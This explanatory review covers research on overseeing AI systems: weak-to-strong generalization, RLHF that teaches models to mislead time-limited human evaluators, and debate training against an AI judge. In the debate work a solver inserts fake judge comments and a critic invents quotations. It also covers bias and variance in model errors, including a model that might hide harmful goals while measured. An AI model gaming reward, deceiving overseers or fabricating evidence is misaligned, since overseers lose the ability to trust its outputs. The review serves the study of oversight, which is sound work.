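Later research has tried to explain why students don't simply copy their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reviews three common explanations: the student can represent more than its supervisor, its training constrains it more heavily, or training stops before it absorbs the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long.

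The most precise account comes from Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They study students that can represent only certain patterns, and split a supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. In the simplest case,

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the part it can represent}$$

where *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Suppose *A* is 2, and the supervisor's squared error of 5 consists of one pattern of size 1 and another of size 4. If the student can represent only the smaller pattern, its error is 3. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 6, although the supervisor is exactly as accurate in both cases.

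Li and Cai also prove that comparing several supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they all share, however many unlabelled examples are available, so somebody has to supply correct labels. In their simulations, a supervisor's accuracy predicted its value to the student fairly well when errors had no particular structure (a rank correlation of 0.70) and much less well when they did (0.34). They tested only artificial data and simple students, so how often this happens with language models is an open question. Goel and colleagues tested 12 supervisor-student pairs of language models on 15 tasks, and Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that the gains depend on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other as well as on accuracy.

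Medical images provide a direct comparison of systematic and random errors. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained students on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, and on labels with the same share of random mistakes. The last column gives the difference in AUROC:

| Images | Wrong labels | Effect of systematic instead of random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, two categories | 27.2% | 0.09 to 0.11 worse |
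| Skin lesions, eight categories | 20.5% | 0.08 to 0.20 worse |
| Chest X-rays, 15 categories | 28.3% | 0.03 to 0.04 better |

On skin lesions, the disadvantage was smallest when the students also had 1,000 correct labels. The X-ray result shows that systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. This may be because a model tends to confuse similar findings, so its wrong labels still carry some information about the image, while random labels carry none.

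Burns and colleagues tried discarding doubtful labels, keeping only the 5–20% of examples in each category on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70–80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses the supervisor's internal activity to learn which labels to trust. It cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely derail a student on unfamiliar kinds of data. A filter based on the supervisor's confidence would keep those labels.

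### Training a model to win approval

A model trained for approval can itself produce the cases its overseer misjudges, whereas a student that copies labels repeats a mistake only when the relevant case comes up. Suppose raters wrongly approve any answer with an invented citation, and 1% of a model's answers contain one. The raters' error rate looks low, but every such answer earns a reward, so training can make invented citations more common until most answers have them. Scoring rules that reward guessing have a similar effect, though the fault is in the rule rather than anyone's judgement.

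*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then trains a chatbot to get high scores from it. The researchers had small models answer questions about long passages and write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

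Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program:

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, though the models had barely become more accurate. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test, while a trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set but every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the flawed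 training. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect.

A later replication by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on part of this. They report that the reward models for the question task never saw the passages. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, the main way left to earn a higher reward was to become more persuasive.

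The three researchers gave both models the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate. They repeated only the version with the general reward model and ran no new tests with people. They found a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

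Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read a long text for every answer. That is true of some overseers, but it means the question results are evidence about a badly informed overseer, not about ordinary RLHF. The programming results have held up better, though nobody has repeated them with the full descriptions.

### Debate training against a single AI judge

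AI judges also make systematic errors, and in theory a debater can win by exploiting them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training through debate makes this problem better or worse. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, and RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters.

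The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared three kinds of training:

- **Single judge:** a solver, Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate:** a critic, Bob, first writes a short attack on the solution. The same model learns both roles.
- **Correct answers:** the reward depends on the answer key, which gives a ceiling.

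The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Averaging the votes reduced the effect of the judge's random errors, so mainly its consistent errors could be exploited.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the single judge and the ceiling. The gain was a modest two points, and the researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. With a single judge, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

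The single judge was easy to fool. Alice learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or Bob had written them. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate stopped this trick but not other kinds of exploitation. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training, and they prevented it only by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, Bob learned to quibble over the wording of problems and rarely conceded by the end, although some versions of the instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. The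 paper also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

The results were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge, but Alice's replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics.

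Bob could also be right and still fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying solutions correctly, and he learned to do this well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent, and either would limit how well a good critic could correct a judge's stable errors. The experiment also did not measure how many mistakes Alice and Bob share as copies of one model. Mathematics is a favourable test because the judge can sometimes work out the answer itself. It can't do that for open-ended research or questions of value, where developers would need debate most.

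## Do more capable models err more consistently?

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on a given set of questions, although Zhou and colleagues found that larger models also decline to answer fewer questions. The remaining mistakes could mostly repeat across attempts, because better models have stopped making careless slips, or they could mostly vary, because people now give models long tasks with many chances to slip. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error changes from one attempt to the next.

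### The Hot Mess experiments

The researchers split the error on each question into squared bias and variance, and define "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and 1 means its errors are all inconsistent. If an attempt can only be right or wrong, the score is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the model tried the task again. Model A, which always fails the same 20 questions, scores 0, and Model B, which has a 20% chance of failing each question, scores 0.8. On multiple-choice questions, switching from one wrong option to another also adds variance.

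| Task | What the models did | What counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answered graduate-level science questions | Distance from the right option |
| MMLU | Answered general-knowledge questions | Distance from the right option |
| SWE-bench | Fixed faults in real software projects | Failed unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) |
| Safety questions | Answered questions about matters such as being disconnected | Departure from the answer labelled as safe |
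| Synthetic optimiser | Copied the steps of a program that searches for a function's lowest point | Distance from the lowest point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times, except in the synthetic task, which used small models trained for the purpose. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples before the question also varied between attempts, so the variance there includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

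The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found this rise across the models and tasks. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example for its unusually high variance.

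Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. To test this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much less consistent but about as accurate. However, when the researchers instructed the models to reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the cause of the inconsistency.

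The findings on model size are weaker. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. The reverse happened on the hardest questions, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, except Llama 3 on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

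In the synthetic task, models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to imitate the search program. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. However, they ran these models with randomness switched off, from 4,096 different starting points. The variance must therefore come from the starting points. A model that began at the same point again would make the same error, so these errors are stable in the sense used for chatbots' answers.

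The paper also includes a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These are the impressions of 11 people, and they provide little evidence about what happens when a language model repeats a task.

### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues also had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged its probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged:

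$$\text{error after averaging} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.14. Its total error is 0.20, of which 70% is variance. Averaging seven answers cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total error to 0.08, of which 25% is variance. Averaging more answers can never bring the error below 0.06, the squared bias. An overseer who can repeat a task should therefore care more about the size of the bias than about its share of the total error.

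### A larger noisy share with fewer errors of both kinds

Here are three invented models that each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Questions always failed | Questions failed half the time | Wrong answers per pass | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 160 | 80 | 200 | 10% |
| Newer model | 40 | 60 | 70 | 21% |
| Erratic model | 160 | 240 | 280 | 21% |

A question that a model fails half the time has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. The older model's 80 such questions contribute 20 to the variance, which is 10% of its total error of 200. For the newer model, they contribute 15 of a total error of 70, or about 21%.

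The newer model makes fewer stable errors and fewer noisy ones than the older model, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is twice as high. The erratic model has the same error-incoherence as the newer model but four times as many stable errors. An overseer therefore can't tell from error-incoherence alone how many errors would persist if the questions were repeated. On MMLU, squared bias fell as Qwen3 models grew, even where error-incoherence rose, so larger models probably made fewer stable errors on the same questions.

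### Criticisms and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models got larger. For Gemma 3, errors became more consistent with size in four of the five difficulty groups and only slightly less consistent in the hardest. One of the Hot Mess researchers replied that errors clearly became less consistent in two of the three main comparisons, the survey and the synthetic task. But RobertM's argument is stronger here, because those two comparisons provide the least evidence about repeated attempts by real language models.

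After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call their result on long tasks the most robust. They also replaced the term "incoherence", which had led readers to think of a model that can't pursue a goal, with "error-incoherence". A model may become much better at finishing long tasks while its remaining failures become more varied.

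If each attempt at a question is simply right or wrong, a model that fails more often on that question makes more consistent errors. When its failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, variance falls from 90% of the error to 60%. A commenter on RobertM's post thought even the result on long tasks was trivial, because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes. But the finding that harder questions produced less consistent errors needs some other explanation.

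*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that longer attempts may give more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model is answering. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can justify more. This is a fair objection to claims about how models work, but it matters less to an overseer, who can rerun a task when the reasoning is unusually long, whatever the cause.

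*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that most of the inconsistency comes from models losing track of instructions given much earlier. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision and counting how many failures disappear, but does not report running this test.

The hardest dispute is over what the results imply about AI systems with harmful goals. RobertM complained that the paper comes close to assuming that no model deliberately hides such goals. One of the researchers answered that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But RobertM noted in a separate exchange that such a model could look friendly while people were measuring it. If so, the benchmark would record no error of this kind, and both bias and variance would look low.

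The same commenter argued that a capable system with a wrong goal would have little reason to act at random, so highly varied failures count against a wrong goal as the explanation. Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. The defender concluded that the paper gives "extremely weak evidence" that advanced AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, given how far the experiments are from advanced AI.

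Hägele and colleagues also state a limit of their own. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the gap between what the model does on average and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. The second part could come to dominate as models improve, but the researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, so the experiments can't show how it changes.

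Training on flawed judgements creates a gap between what earns reward and what researchers want. Google DeepMind's solver learned to insert fake comments because they earned reward, so training made a highly stable error more common.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Later studies mostly use other measures, and their results are mixed. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the probabilities that Qwen3 models gave to each possible next token with those of a larger Qwen3 model. From 1.7 to 14 billion weights, squared bias and variance both shrank, but variance's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49%. This agrees with the Hot Mess result on hard questions, but it describes the spread over possible next tokens, not complete answers.

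Chakrabarti also found that one chance error in an answer can lead to others. In the smallest model, 74% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 29% in a model with 8 billion weights. After an unsupported claim, the rates work out at about 80% and 50%. The larger model went wrong less often in both cases, but one unsupported claim raised its risk of another by 71%, compared with 8% in the smallest model. A reader could therefore see several false claims that fit together, even if a fresh attempt at the question would have avoided the first one.

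*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides evidence that among agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, a more accurate model can err more consistently. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, searching for and reading documents along the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.5% accuracy and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 73.7%, but 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude made consistent errors on roughly 10% of all questions, and Llama on roughly 6%. Taking a majority vote over three attempts raised accuracy by at most two points for any of the models.

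Three details weaken this comparison. Mehta counts a wrong result as consistent if the agent took no more than two different sequences of actions over ten runs, even if its wrong answers differed. About 30% of the consistent failures on the hardest questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The two models also come from different companies, so the gap may reflect how each company trains its models rather than their general ability.

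Other agent studies find a lot of noise. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Their measure gives consistent success the highest score, so rising accuracy alone should have improved the scores.

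*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from 11 model families tended to drift gradually away from the sequence of tool calls that usually led to success. Drift varied most between runs on tasks that an agent sometimes solved. When an agent always failed a task, it tended to take the same wrong path each time. The gradual drift fits the idea that variance builds up over a long task, but the repeated wrong paths show that stable errors also occur in this kind of work.

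In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) found that consistent and inconsistent failures increased together. They gave agents tasks such as changing a password, then added complications, including messages from people with no authority to change the task. Thirteen models attempted each task four times. With the complications, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved on some attempts but not all rose from 9% to 27%. It failed another 56% on all four attempts, and those tasks account for about four-fifths of its failed attempts. The strongest models generally became less consistent, but every model lost more tasks to complete failure than to inconsistency.

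A model that fails every time may still fail in a different way each time. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) checked this for models that had to follow a winding path in an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs by the same model both failed, they gave an identical wrong sequence 42–74% of the time. The figure was 46.5% for GPT-5.4 and 74.3% for GLM-4.6V, both recent commercial models. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain that much agreement.

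### Noisier errors that are also more alike

Two studies, one by Kim, Garg and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models share more of their errors. This is compatible with the Hot Mess results, because error-incoherence compares one model's attempts with each other, while the two studies compare different models. A model's answers can vary more between attempts, relative to its total error, while the errors it repeats increasingly match those of other models.

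To see how, suppose the invented example has two older models and two newer ones, and all four always fail the same 40 trap questions. Each older model also has 120 stable errors of its own. The newer models have no stable errors beyond the traps, and all other failures occur independently.

| | Two older models | Two newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence of each | 10% | 21% |
| Questions both fail in one pass | about 67 | about 41 |
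| Share of those that are traps | 60% | 98% |

Each newer model's errors vary more from run to run, and almost all the errors the two newer models share now come from questions that lead every model to the same wrong answer. Developers removed the consistent errors that differed between models and left the ones that every model makes.

Using one model to check another becomes less useful for catching stable errors. An older model could expose most of the other older model's 160 stable errors, because it shares only about 55 of them: the 40 traps and about 15 others that coincide by chance. A newer model could expose none of the other newer model's 40. But in each generation, both models miss the same number of traps, 40. To find out whether real models are improving in this respect, researchers would have to count the errors that persist through both repetition and a change of model, instead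 of reporting shares.
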